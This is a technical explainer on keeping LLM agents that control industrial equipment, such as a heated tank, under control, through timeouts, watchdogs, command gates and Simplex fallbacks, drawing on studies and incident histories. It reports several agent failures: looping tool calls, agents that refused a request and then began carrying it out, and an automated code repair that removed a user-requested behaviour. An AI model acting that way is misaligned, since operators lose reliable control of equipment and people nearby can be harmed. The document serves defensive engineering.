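A real agent could do much worse. At least one of the 53 timings on the dual-heater rig was over a minute, and a rate of 1 in 53 would cause about 27 spurious trips a day. This estimate is rough because it comes from a small sample of an old model's replies, but even a few false alarms a day may lead operators to ignore or bypass the protection.

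Equipment usually avoids spurious trips by waiting for several late replies in a row before it trips. If delays are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and spurious trips almost disappear. But whatever delays one reply often delays the next. The table compares independent delays with a case in which half of all late replies are immediately followed by another.

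| Late replies in a row needed for fallback | Spurious trips, independent delays | Spurious trips, linked delays | Extra warming at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 a day | 1.4 a day | None |
| 2 | 1 in about 2 years | 5 a week | 1.4 °C |
| 3 | 1 in about 1,900 years | 2.5 a week | 2.9 °C |

When delays are linked, each extra minute of waiting only halves the number of spurious trips but reduces the safety margin by a fixed amount.

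An agent's slow replies can cluster in one part of a session. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested language models as the decision-makers for a humanoid robot, using scripted commands and artificial sensor readings. Three cloud models had median reply times of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds, and their slowest 5 percent of replies took at least 8.5 to 13.0 seconds, depending on the model. These tests used caching, so the provider didn't have to reprocess the unchanged part of the prompt for each reply. In an earlier run without caching, the median rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in it, as the conversation history grew. More than half of the replies late in that session would have missed a one-minute deadline.

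Caching the prompt and shortening the history address the cause of a slowdown like this, while waiting for another miss does little. With both changes, the median fell below 5 seconds for two of the three models and was 4.5 seconds for the third.

### Slow or dead?

Unless something guarantees a maximum delay, no timeout can eliminate spurious trips. Suppose the PLC has received nothing for 150 seconds. The agent may have crashed, or it may be slow and reply at 151 seconds. Until that reply arrives, the PLC has the same evidence in both cases, so no program could tell them apart. A longer timeout has the same problem, because a slow reply could still arrive just after it expires.

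*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) is about computers that must agree on a yes or a no by exchanging messages. It proves that if messages can take any length of time, every method of reaching agreement might run forever, even if only one computer fails. Roughly, the proof shows that as long as both answers are still possible, an unlucky delay can keep both possible. Solutions exist when delays have a known limit.

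The tank is an easier case because the PLC can switch to its own control without anyone's agreement. A short cable between two local computers also comes close to having a known maximum delay, so a missing local heartbeat is strong evidence of a fault. A remote language model has no guaranteed maximum delay, so its silence is weaker evidence of a fault.

In 1996, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed that computers can reach agreement using an unreliable failure detector, which may wrongly suspect that working computers have crashed. Their weakest detector is enough if more than half of the computers keep working. It must eventually suspect every crashed computer and stop suspecting at least one working computer. Engineers can take a similar approach with equipment by choosing a fallback that does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The tank's baseline controller is such a fallback, because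 switching to it by mistake only reduces efficiency somewhat.

An adaptive detector replaces the fixed timeout with one based on recent delays. The best-known design, the phi accrual detector of Naohiro Hayashibara and colleagues (2004), records the gaps between recent heartbeats and estimates the chance that a working sender would be silent for this long. It reports the result on a logarithmic scale:

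φ = −log₁₀(chance that a working sender would be this late)

A φ of 3 means a chance of 1 in 1,000. The original design assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. With the average and spread of reply times measured on the dual-heater rig, the same method would give a φ of 3 after about 86 seconds.

However, language models' delays may not fit a bell curve. The simulated heaters' 148 decisions took 12.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9 seconds, so φ would reach 3 after about 40 seconds. But one decision took 93 seconds, which would almost never happen under a bell curve. A detector for language models would work better if it used the measured frequency of such long delays, which requires thousands of recorded replies.

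An adaptive timeout can also grow too long. If the agent slows down gradually, as in the uncached humanoid session, the detector accepts longer and longer silences, even though the tank still heats just as fast. The adaptive value can safely shorten the timeout or warn an operator early, but the process safety time must set a fixed maximum.

### Timeouts already in use

Existing systems differ in what restarts the timer and in what happens when it runs out. The newest example, the Agent Status Protocol, is an October 2026 proposal for showing the state of AI agents on a shared dashboard (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026). Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and a server marks the agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message. This lets an agent miss one heartbeat without being marked unreachable, and the extra half interval allows for network delay.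 Operators can change the 2.5 multiplier, but not to less than 2.

PROFIsafe carries safety signals over ordinary industrial networks. It numbers its messages, and a repeated or out-of-order message doesn't count as a sign that the sender is still working. Drone software has separate rules for losing contact with the ground station and with an external computer that steers the drone. Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth.

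| System | What restarts the timer | Typical timeout | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Status Protocol | Any message from the agent | 2.5 declared intervals, or 2.5 s to 12.5 min | Shows the agent as unreachable |
| PROFIsafe | A new, correctly numbered message that passes an error check | Usually well under a second | Sets outputs to fail-safe values, often off |
| Drone losing its ground station (ArduPilot software) | A heartbeat from the ground station | 5 s by default | Can return home or land, depending on settings |
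| Drone losing an external computer (PX4 software) | A steady stream of messages, at least two a second | About 1 s by default | Can hold position, return or land, depending on settings |
| Spacecraft command-loss timer | A command from Earth | Usually days | Tries to restore contact, for example with a backup radio, or enters a safe mode |

The long timeout suits a spacecraft because routine gaps between commands are long and nobody can go and repair the craft. Unlike the other responses, this one also allows for a possible fault in the spacecraft's own receiver. A remote pumping station could likewise try a second network connection before it stops waiting for the agent, if the process allows enough time.

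The Agent Status Protocol would need two changes before it could protect equipment. It lets the agent declare its own interval, and the longest one gives a timeout of 12.5 minutes, more than the half-full tank's 7 minutes. The PLC should instead use a fixed timeout set by the plant's engineers. The protocol also restores an unreachable agent's status as soon as it sends any message. That is reasonable for a dashboard, but equipment needs stricter rules for returning control to the agent.

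The drone rules don't suit a language model that sends its own messages. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports median decision times of 0.65 to 3.05 seconds, so none of the models could send two commands a second by itself. Software on the drone keeps it stable between decisions. A local program could repeat the model's last command often enough to keep the timer from expiring, but the drone would then keep following that command after the model had stopped.

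### A fast heartbeat and a slower expiry

Two timers let the equipment detect when either the local software or the agent goes silent. The local software that connects the agent to the tank sends a heartbeat every second, and the PLC falls back after three seconds without one. Each of the agent's decisions also has its own number and expires 150 seconds after the PLC accepts it. The decision is therefore a lease, a permission or command that ends at a stated time unless renewed. Only a new decision from the agent can renew it. If the local software resends the old decision, the number is unchanged, so the expiry timer keeps running.

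| What goes wrong at full power | What triggers the fallback | Warming before the timer runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The local computer crashes or its cable breaks | Heartbeat timeout, 3 s | Less than 0.1 °C |
| The remote model or the internet connection stops | Decision expiry, 150 s | Up to 3.6 °C |
| The local software keeps repeating an old decision | Decision expiry, 150 s | Up to 3.6 °C |
| The agent keeps sending new but wrong decisions | Neither timer | The gate or the SIS has to act |

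The PLC should also reject a decision based on old readings, say more than a minute old. Otherwise a slow reply could start another 150 seconds at full power based on an outdated water temperature. One lost reply doesn't usually cause a fallback. If replies normally take 34 seconds, the next one arrives about two minutes after the last accepted decision, 30 seconds before that decision expires.

The right expiry depends on the command. At 30 kW, with 10 kW escaping to the surroundings, a half-full tank takes about 35 minutes to warm from 70 °C to 90 °C. If the expiry is set by rule of thumb to half the process safety time, that command could last about 17 minutes, and a full-power command three and a half minutes, less the few seconds for checking and switching. If the agent writes a setpoint of 70 °C and the PLC controls the heater, the command could last for hours, since holding that temperature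 does no damage. Longer expiries for harmless commands reduce spurious trips without adding much risk.

When a decision expires, the system can also keep using an old policy instead of stopping. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) applies this to a language model that adjusts how computers near a road schedule tasks for self-driving vehicles. The model averaged 3.0 seconds per call, too slow to guide each round of scheduling, so the scheduler falls back on the last accepted policy or a built-in default. An old policy is acceptable if it still responds to current conditions, as a temperature setpoint does. A fixed heater power doesn't respond to the water temperature, so when it expires the PLC should return to its own temperature loop.

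If the local software gets stuck but keeps sending heartbeats, the fault isn't caught until the slower expiry. A watchdog can catch it sooner.

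## How does a watchdog catch an agent that is running but stuck?

A watchdog can catch a stuck program only if the signal that restarts its countdown depends on the program doing its job.

### A countdown with its own clock

A hardware watchdog is a counter with an output wire. Suppose one sits beside the tank's PLC and controls a relay in the heater's supply:

1. The counter starts at two seconds and counts down on its own clock.
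2. Once a second, after completing its program cycle, the PLC sends a pulse that puts the counter back to two seconds.
3. If the counter reaches zero, the relay opens and the heater loses power. At full power, the water warms by only about 0.05 °C in those two seconds.
4. The relay stays open until a person resets it.

If the watchdog shared the PLC's clock and that clock stopped, both would freeze and the heater would stay on. The direct wire to the relay matters because crashed software can't be relied on to switch anything off. *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) recommends a separate chip for these reasons. It also warns against letting the main program change the watchdog's settings, since a runaway program could disable it.

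Step 4 guards against a failure Ganssle saw in a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. The gauge's software crashed, and the watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code was still running, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the beam's path.

### Windows and questions

A simple watchdog accepts a pulse at any time before its countdown reaches zero. If a program gets stuck in a tight loop that includes the pulse instruction, the countdown keeps resetting and the watchdog misses the fault. A windowed watchdog also treats an early pulse as a fault. The tank's version might accept a pulse only between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the last one. A stuck program usually runs much faster or slower than normal, so it is unlikely to send a pulse within that window by accident.

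A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a changing number, and the processor has to return the matching answer within the window. The processor computes the answer by running test calculations, so it will fail if it calculates wrongly, even if it answers on time. Ganssle describes a simpler, related method in which the program adds one fixed number to a running total at the start of its main loop and another at the end. The program sends the pulse only if the total is right, and the total will be wrong if it skipped the first addition.

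| Watchdog | What restarts it | Fault it adds to those caught | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any pulse before the countdown ends | A crash or hang that stops the pulses | A loop that keeps sending pulses |
| Windowed | A pulse that is neither early nor late | A runaway loop that sends pulses too fast | Wrong calculations at the right speed |
| Question-and-answer | The right answer, within the window | A processor that calculates wrongly | A program that passes the test but neglects its job |

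Passing a watchdog's check is especially weak evidence that a language model is doing its job. If the PLC sent the agent a test question every minute, a correct answer would show only that the model was reachable and could answer. The agent might still have done nothing about the water for an hour.

### The watchdog in Toyota's engine software

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Schwarz's family and Bookout sued Toyota, and the case was at trial on 11 October 2013 (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had led a team that examined Toyota's code over about 18 months.

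The 2005 Camry's engine computer ran 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on one processor. Barr's testimony slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, report that a timer interrupt restarted the watchdog. This interrupt makes the processor pause at fixed intervals to run a short routine, whatever the tasks are doing, so the routine could keep restarting the watchdog after a task had died.

Barr lists what happened when each of 24 tasks died, based on vehicle tests and code analysis. The watchdog caught one death. Other protections responded to eight, sometimes only after the driver moved a pedal, and 15 went undetected in at least one test.

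The most serious case was a task the slides call Task X, which calculated how far to open the throttle. A second task moved the throttle to whatever value Task X had last written. In one test, Task X stopped running while the cruise control was set to 68 mph. The throttle stuck open, the car passed 90 mph, and no protection acted for 30 seconds. The main processor's five fail-safe modes ran inside Task X, so they stopped too. A separate monitor chip could cut the engine, but it responded only to a change at the brake pedal. If the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the chip acted only after the driver fully released the brake.

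Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr quotes Toyota's expert as pointing to the system's "layers of protection" and calling the brake check a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that no sensible designer would require a driver to release the brake in an emergency.

Toyota could also point to an earlier NASA investigation for the US road-safety regulator. In February 2011, NASA's engineers reported that they found no electronic fault that explained the large unintended accelerations drivers had described. They added that this did not clear the system, since no practical amount of testing could prove it free of errors. Barr argues that NASA worked from incorrect information. NASA believed the processor's memory could correct flipped bits, but it couldn't. Toyota had also put peak use of one critical memory area at 41 percent,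 while Barr calculated 94 percent. NASA also did not receive the monitor chip's code.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Barr accepted that he couldn't identify the exact defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The vehicle tests cited in his slides show what happens after a task dies, but not how often tasks die on the road. His criticism of the watchdog is stronger than his explanation of the crash, because it doesn't depend on what happened in 2007. It still comes from one side's expert, although Barr noted that Toyota's expert had not rebutted it.

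Ganssle describes a better arrangement, in which each task adds one to its own counter whenever it runs and a separate watchdog task compares the counts with expected ranges. A task that runs every 50 milliseconds should reach about 20 in a second. If every count is in range, the watchdog task resets them to zero and restarts the hardware countdown.

The tank's local software can use the same method for its heartbeat. One part of the software reads the probe every second, and another passes on the agent's decisions. If the software sends a heartbeat only after both parts have checked in, a fault in either one stops the heartbeats. The PLC then falls back within about four seconds, instead of waiting up to 150 seconds for the last decision to expire. The part that handles decisions should check in even when no decision has arrived, since the agent may still be working on one.

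### Clementine's lost fuel

A timeout that runs inside the program it protects can fail along with that program. Clementine, a US military spacecraft, mapped the Moon in early 1994 and then set off for an asteroid. NASA records that on 7 May, a computer problem made a thruster fire until the propellant was gone. The National Academies attribute the failure to a software error and report that the team had to abandon the asteroid flyby.

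According to Ganssle, the designers had foreseen that a thruster might stay on and had written a software timeout to shut it off, but the timeout stopped working when the computer hung. The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, which the project had left unused over the lead software designer's objections. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes with no effect before a hardware reset brought the computer back.

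Accounts of what happened differ. Astronomy's *Feb. 19, 1994* describes one thruster misfiring for 11 minutes, while *Crash and Burn*, on Ganssle's site, describes a sequencing error that opened the valves of four thrusters. A watchdog might not have saved the fuel. The software team itself thought a simple one could have missed this failure, as it would have if the faulty code had kept sending pulses. A hardware timer that closed the valves after the longest burn the mission needed would have worked whatever the computer was doing.

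Controllers had already needed about 16 hardware resets to revive the computer, and the National Academies' *Mission Implementation* reports that Clementine launched before the team had finished writing and testing the spacecraft's software.

NASA's Mars Pathfinder had a similar problem in 1997. Each cycle, one of its programs checked whether another had finished its work, and restarted the computer if it hadn't. The restarts reduced observing time, but they kept the spacecraft usable while engineers found the bug and sent up a fix.

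### Agents that go round in circles

A language-model agent usually works in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, such as a request to read a thermometer. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step. Nothing guarantees that the loop will end, so the agent can stay busy without making progress, a condition engineers call livelock.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured how often this happened with seven models released in 2023 and 2024. Each agent could read and write files and run Python code, for at most 10 turns. One task was a harmless request to calculate an average profit. Another was a request to delete a patient's record for fun, and two were dilemmas, such as whether to change a transplant-style waiting list to save a child. The researchers counted three or more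 identical tool calls in a row as a livelock.

When the agents went straight to work without a prompt to reflect first, the results were:

| Task | Runs with a livelock | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calculation | 1 of 7 | Llama-3.1 |
| Malicious deletion | 3 of 7 | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 |
| Two dilemmas | 5 of 14 | GPT-4o (both), DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 |

In one example from the harmless task, the agent calculated the right average early on, then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B never met the criterion for livelock. The figures show that such loops occur, but they can't give a failure rate for current agents because each model ran each task only once, without physical equipment.

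Yu and colleagues propose a supervision layer that tracks the real state of the task, detects loops and forces the agent to stop. They replayed recorded runs in which an agent had refused a request in words and then started to carry it out, and the layer's checks flagged every one before the agent changed anything. They didn't report a similar replay for loops, so the loop detector remains untested.

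Their definition of a loop also wouldn't work for the tank. Suppose the PLC sends the agent the temperature with each request, so its only tool call sets the heater power. When the water is at 70 °C and losing heat at 10 kW, a good agent makes the same call every minute, all day, to set the heater to 10 kW. A rule against three identical calls in a row would stop it at the third decision. If the agent had to take its own readings, the rule would also miss one that alternated between reading the temperature and reading the water level without making a decision.

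A better detector checks whether the equipment is responding as expected. If the agent is reheating the tank at 30 kW with a 10 kW loss, the water should warm by about 1.4 °C in five minutes. If it doesn't, continuing the same command is unlikely to help, and the fault may be in the heater, the probe or the agent.

Budgets can stop loops that a detector misses. The local software might allow the agent eight tool calls and 55 seconds for each decision. If either runs out, the software should end the attempt without sending a command. Vyas and Mercangöz's laboratory system instead applied the best proposal it had, which is tolerable with 0.3 W heaters but not with a 100 kW heater. A budget can also run out partway through an operation. If the agent drains half the tank and stops before refilling it, the process safety time falls from 14 minutes to 7. The PLC therefore needs its own way to finish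 or reverse any operation that the agent can start.

### A watchdog for the tank

The tank's watchdog can combine these checks. In this version the agent sets the heater power directly, and the PLC runs the following steps every second:

```
if a new decision is due:                  # once a minute
    send the agent a new request number and the probe reading
    fresh = reading was less than 5 s old

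if a reply arrives with the current request number:
    in_time = reply took less than 55 s
    valid   = command gate accepts the command
    if fresh and in_time and valid:
        set the heater to the commanded power
        schedule a power-meter check in 10 s

if a power-meter check is due:
    if measured power is within 5 kW of the command:
        countdown = 140 s                  # the only restart

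countdown = countdown - 1 s
if countdown has reached zero:
    stop accepting the agent's commands
    hold the tank at 60 °C with the PLC's own loop
    call an operator
```

The request number stops an old reply from counting as a new decision. The 5 and 55 seconds add up to the one-minute limit on how old the readings behind a command can be. The 10-second wait and the 140-second countdown add up to the 150-second expiry.

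The power meter detects when a command has no effect. If the heater's fuse has blown, the agent can keep ordering heat and every message will look normal, but the measured power stays at zero and the countdown runs out. A heater stuck at full power also fails this check. In that case, handing over to the PLC's own loop wouldn't help, because the loop controls the heater through the same switch. If the meter shows far more power than the agent ordered, the PLC should immediately open a second switch further up the supply.

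All these steps depend on the PLC, so the separate two-second watchdog still has to cut the heater's power if the PLC hangs. An agent that orders full power every minute can also pass all four tests. Its readings are fresh, its replies are prompt, the heater responds, and the command is valid unless the gate's rules account for the water temperature.

### Restarting the agent is a separate job

Many software watchdogs restart a stuck program. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name for agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. A language model writes each agent's code, and each agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. If an agent crashes, a supervisor program restarts only that agent, with its saved data. If an agent's code keeps producing errors, the system sends the code and the error message to a language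 model for repair.

In a demonstration, a user asked for an agent that would count the people a camera detected and divide by zero once the count reached 10. The agent hit the error three times in four seconds. The language model rewrote the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12 without restarting. Meanwhile, a lamp controlled by other agents kept working.

The repair worked by removing a division that the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." In the tank's software, a line written to halt the agent above 75 °C could look like the same kind of bug, and deleting it would get the agent running again. The demonstration was a single run, and the researchers report no success rates for repairs.

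Restarting also takes time. After repeated crashes, Wactorz waits longer before each new attempt, eventually up to an hour. The delay is sensible if the agent depends on a service that is down, but a heater left at full power would damage the tank in 14 minutes. The PLC should therefore make the heater safe without waiting for a successful restart.

Once the equipment is safe, software can choose how to recover the agent. *Software watchdog*, by the embedded operating system maker QNX, describes this choice as the advantage of a software watchdog over a hardware one, which forces a full reset. For a language-model agent, one choice is how much of the conversation history to restore. Restoring all of it may lead the model back into the same loop, but restoring none leaves the model with no record that it had, for example, half drained a tank. The restarted agent should get a short record of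 unfinished operations and fresh readings.

Restarts can also hide a fault. Ganssle describes a product whose customers complained only that it had become slow. An electrical fault was crashing its processor up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it each time. The tank's local software should log every restart and, after perhaps three in an hour, leave the agent off and call someone.

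## What stops a dangerous command?

An agent that keeps ordering full power can still pass the watchdog test, so a command gate has to check each order against fixed rules and the current state of the equipment.

### One command through the gate

Suppose the water is at 77 °C and the heater is running at 80 kW. The agent should be cutting the power, but it orders 100 kW. A gate in the tank's PLC could handle the order like this:

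1. The gate checks the format. The order must name a device that exists, a number and a unit. "Heater 1, 100 kW" passes, and "warm it up a bit" fails.
2. It checks the agent's authority. This agent may set the heater's power, but it may not change the gate's limits, silence an alarm or alter the SIS, whatever reason it gives.
3. It applies fixed limits. The heater accepts 0 to 100 kW, so the order passes. If the agent wrote setpoints instead, the 75 °C ceiling would apply here.
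4. It limits the rate of change to, say, 25 kW in any minute. A rise of 20 kW passes. If the limit were 25 kW per command, an agent could get round it by sending four commands in a row.
5. It applies interlocks, rules that depend on the state of the plant. Water must cover the heating element and the drain valve must be closed. Both are true.
6. It predicts the result. The order could stay in force for about 160 seconds, which covers the 150-second expiry and the time the heater takes to stop. In that time, 100 kW would warm the water by 3.8 °C, to 80.8 °C. The SIS trips at 80 °C, so the gate rejects the order.
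7. If the order had passed, the PLC would have carried it out at once. After a delay, the checks might no longer hold, because an operator could have opened the drain valve in the meantime.

The tank can still overheat after the gate rejects the new command, because the previous command for 80 kW is still in force. That command passed the gate's test a minute ago, when the water was cooler. From 77 °C, it would heat the water to about 80.1 °C in 160 seconds, so it now fails the same test. The gate therefore has to retest the command in force as well as test the new one. Here both fail, so the baseline controller takes over and keeps the heater off until the water has cooled.

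*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence to grade the actions that language models recommend to plant operators. The evaluator checks the format, the evidence, the model's understanding of the hazard, its authority and the plant's procedures, and the predicted physical result. An action that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however well it scores on the others. Holding, verifying or calling a person can count as the right answer. In one distillation-column case, the model lacks the authority to act and has to escalate.

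Two of these rules would suit a live gate. The model's authority can shrink when the evidence is poor, but a request from the model can't expand it. The plant profile also fixes how far ahead the prediction looks, so the model can't choose a period too short to show the harm. For example, a 30-second prediction would miss the harm from running at full power at 77 °C, because the water reaches only 77.7 °C in that time. ADMITBench offers a design for a gate, but it is an offline test covering two plants, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any model, so it doesn't show how well such a gate works.

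The SIS's hard-wired trip is the backup for all seven steps. It has its own temperature probe, which controls a relay that needs current to keep the heater's power connected. If the temperature reaches 80 °C or a wire breaks, the relay opens and cuts power to the heater. The circuit has no network connection, so the agent cannot raise the trip point. But the trip protects only against overheating, so the gate has to cover every other hazard.

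### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The prediction step is a small version of an architecture called Simplex. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s to try out new control software on running equipment, and Sha set out the general argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has a high-performing but unverified controller, a baseline controller, and a switching rule. The rule lets the unverified controller run the equipment only while the baseline controller could still return it to a safe state. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose flight computers back up sophisticated new control software with simpler control laws based on those of the older 747.

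The switching rule depends on which states the baseline controller can recover from, and equipment can leave those states well before anything breaks. The exothermic reactor produces 50 kW of heat at its normal temperature, and this doubles with every 10 °C rise. If its cooling system can remove at most 80 kW, cooling alone can't bring the temperature back down once the reactor is about 7 °C too hot. The switch therefore has to happen before that point, even if the vessel could withstand another 50 °C.

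The tank is more forgiving. Its baseline controller can turn the heater off, and the water stops warming soon afterwards. The danger comes from whatever heat the heater adds before that happens. If 160 seconds may pass, the highest safe temperature for full power is

80 − (160 × 100) ÷ (1,000 × 4.19) ≈ 76.2 °C.

The gate must therefore block full power above about 76 °C. In a half-full tank, the limit falls to about 72 °C, so the gate needs a working level sensor or must always use the lower limit.

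A PLC that retested the command every second could stop the heater within about 12 seconds, and could then allow full power up to 79.7 °C. But a probe that lags by 30 seconds reads 0.7 °C low at full power, which is more than the remaining 0.3 °C margin. So the 160-second allowance is worth keeping, even with faster checks.

Engineers using ordinary Simplex have to verify the baseline controller and work out in advance where it can recover the equipment. Black-box Simplex, which Usama Mehmood and colleagues published in 2022, avoids both tasks by checking a specific escape plan for each command. Suppose an agent drives a warehouse robot. For each move the agent proposes, a backup planner works out how the robot could stop safely afterwards. A checker simulates the move followed by the stop. If the whole path is clear, the robot makes the move and stores the stopping plan. Otherwise, it follows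 the stopping plan it stored last time, which the checker has already approved.

In this design, the checker and its model of the robot need verification, but the agent and the backup planner don't. The method also gives the agent more freedom than a region fixed in advance. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that it requires heavy computation, which may not finish in time on a small computer. If the check runs out of time, the robot falls back on the stored plan.

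### Limiting the power with a barrier

A control barrier function restricts how fast the equipment may approach a limit. Engineers first define a quantity, h, that is positive when the equipment is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, h is the gap between the water temperature T and 80 °C:

h = 80 − T

The rule is that h may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself each second:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

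With k at 0.001 per second, the gap between the water's temperature and the limit may close by at most 0.1 percent per second. The water may warm by at most 0.01 °C per second when it is 10 °C below the limit, and by at most 0.002 °C per second when it is 2 °C below. At the limit, it is not allowed to warm at all.

To turn this into a power limit, note that warming 1,000 kg of water by 1 °C per second would take 4,190 kW, on top of any heat the tank loses. The maximum power in kilowatts is therefore

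losses + 0.001 × 4,190 × (80 − T) = losses + 4.19 × (80 − T).

The gate allows about 42 kW plus losses at 70 °C and 8 kW plus losses at 78 °C. If the agent orders 100 kW at 78 °C, the gate reduces the order to 8 kW plus losses.

Overestimating the tank's heat losses can make the limit ineffective. If the gate allows for 10 kW of losses but the tank is losing nothing, the water will climb towards 82.4 °C and the SIS will trip before it gets there. Leaving the losses out of the calculation is safer. A tank that loses 10 kW then can't get hotter than 77.6 °C, which is still well above its normal 70 °C.

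The Simplex prediction can also give a power limit for each temperature. The gate allows any power that would keep the water below 80 °C for 160 seconds. This limit follows the same formula with k = 1/160, or about 0.006 per second. The table leaves out losses.

| Water temperature | Maximum power, 160-second prediction | Maximum power, barrier with k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 100 kW | 84 kW |
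| 70 °C | 100 kW | 42 kW |
| 76 °C | 100 kW | 17 kW |
| 78 °C | 52 kW | 8 kW |
| 79 °C | 26 kW | 4 kW |

The smaller k slows the heating long before the water is dangerously hot, but a fault near the limit does less harm. Reheating the tank from 60 °C to 70 °C takes 7 minutes at full power and almost 12 minutes under the barrier. If the agent stops sending commands after ordering the maximum at 78 °C, the water warms by only 0.3 °C in the next 160 seconds.

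Most machines have several actuators, so the software searches in every control cycle for the permitted command closest to the one requested. Jäger and colleagues list two problems with this. Near the limit, small fluctuations can turn the restriction on and off repeatedly, which wears out actuators. The search may also find no permitted command. If the water reached 81 °C, for example, the tank's formula would call for about −4 kW plus losses. The heater can't cool the water, so it couldn't comply unless the losses exceeded 4 kW.

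### Switching or limiting?

Limiting a command works when the reduced value still makes sense. A gate can reduce heater power, for example, but a command to open a door has no value to reduce. Limiting can also make a combination of commands unsafe. If an agent raises a burner's fuel and air together and the gate reduces only the air, unburnt fuel can build up in the burner. The gate should reject both commands instead.

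An agent also needs to know when the gate has changed its command. Suppose the agent orders 100 kW, the gate passes 17 kW, and nobody tells the agent. The water warms far more slowly than the agent expects, so it may conclude that the heater is faulty. The tank's watchdog compares the measured power with the command, so it could make the same mistake unless it uses the reduced figure, as it should.

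Switching to the baseline controller is more disruptive than limiting commands, but it makes a faulty agent obvious and removes it from control. A limiter can hide the problem for weeks by correcting bad commands without alerting anyone. The tank could use both methods. The gate would reduce and log an occasional excessive command, but after perhaps three in an hour, it would hand control to the baseline controller and call an operator.

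Some systems blend the two controllers' commands instead, giving the baseline controller more weight as the danger grows. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the agent steers left round a pillar and the baseline controller steers right, averaging their commands can send the machine straight into it.

### Simplex on real machines

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used small neural networks to control two physical machines. One was a pendulum that a motor had to keep upright on the end of a rotating arm. Every 4 milliseconds, the network proposed a motor voltage. A monitor combined the angles and speeds into an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the baseline controller could recover. The baseline controller took over when the index rose above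 1, and the network regained control only when it fell below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds prevented rapid switching between controllers. When the researchers pushed the pendulum and the network made the wobble worse, the baseline controller restored the balance.

The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict future ones, because the computer had little time to spare. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could in theory push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, though this never happened in their tests.

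The other machine was a wheeled rover driving down a corridor about two metres wide. As the rover approached an obstacle, its safety software used a laser scanner to limit its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally ordered a stop that a person had to acknowledge. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. They also simulated an attacker who raised the network's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover still completed the 20-metre course, and the software slowed it in the bends.

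The attack test is only partly reassuring. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the rover's sides narrow to avoid needless stops in the corridor. They argued that narrow zones were enough partly because of the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit. These were also demonstration runs, so they show that the mechanism works but give no failure rate.

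Jäger and colleagues tested a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. A baseline controller took over if the software predicted that the robot would reach a position from which neither of two baseline controllers was certain to recover. One baseline controller was cautious and could recover from more positions, and the other was faster. The researchers injected faults, such as reversed steering, and varied how far ahead the software predicted the robot's position.

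| Look-ahead | Worst deviation, idealised simulation | Worst deviation, realistic simulation | Worst deviation, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | Not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the safety proof, the shortest look-ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The same setting failed badly in the realistic simulation, which added wheel slip and sensor noise. A half-second look-ahead was enough in that simulation but not always on the physical robot. Only the 0.75-second setting kept the robot within the limit in every physical test. The proof was correct for its equations, but the physical robot moved differently from the one they described. The tank's 160-second figure should also be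 checked by timing the real switch, heater and probe.

Using two baseline controllers helped slightly. In the idealised simulation, the robot could stray 0.44 metres on average before a takeover, compared with 0.41 metres with the cautious controller alone. But on the physical robot, the only violations at half a second occurred when the two-controller version switched straight to the faster controller.

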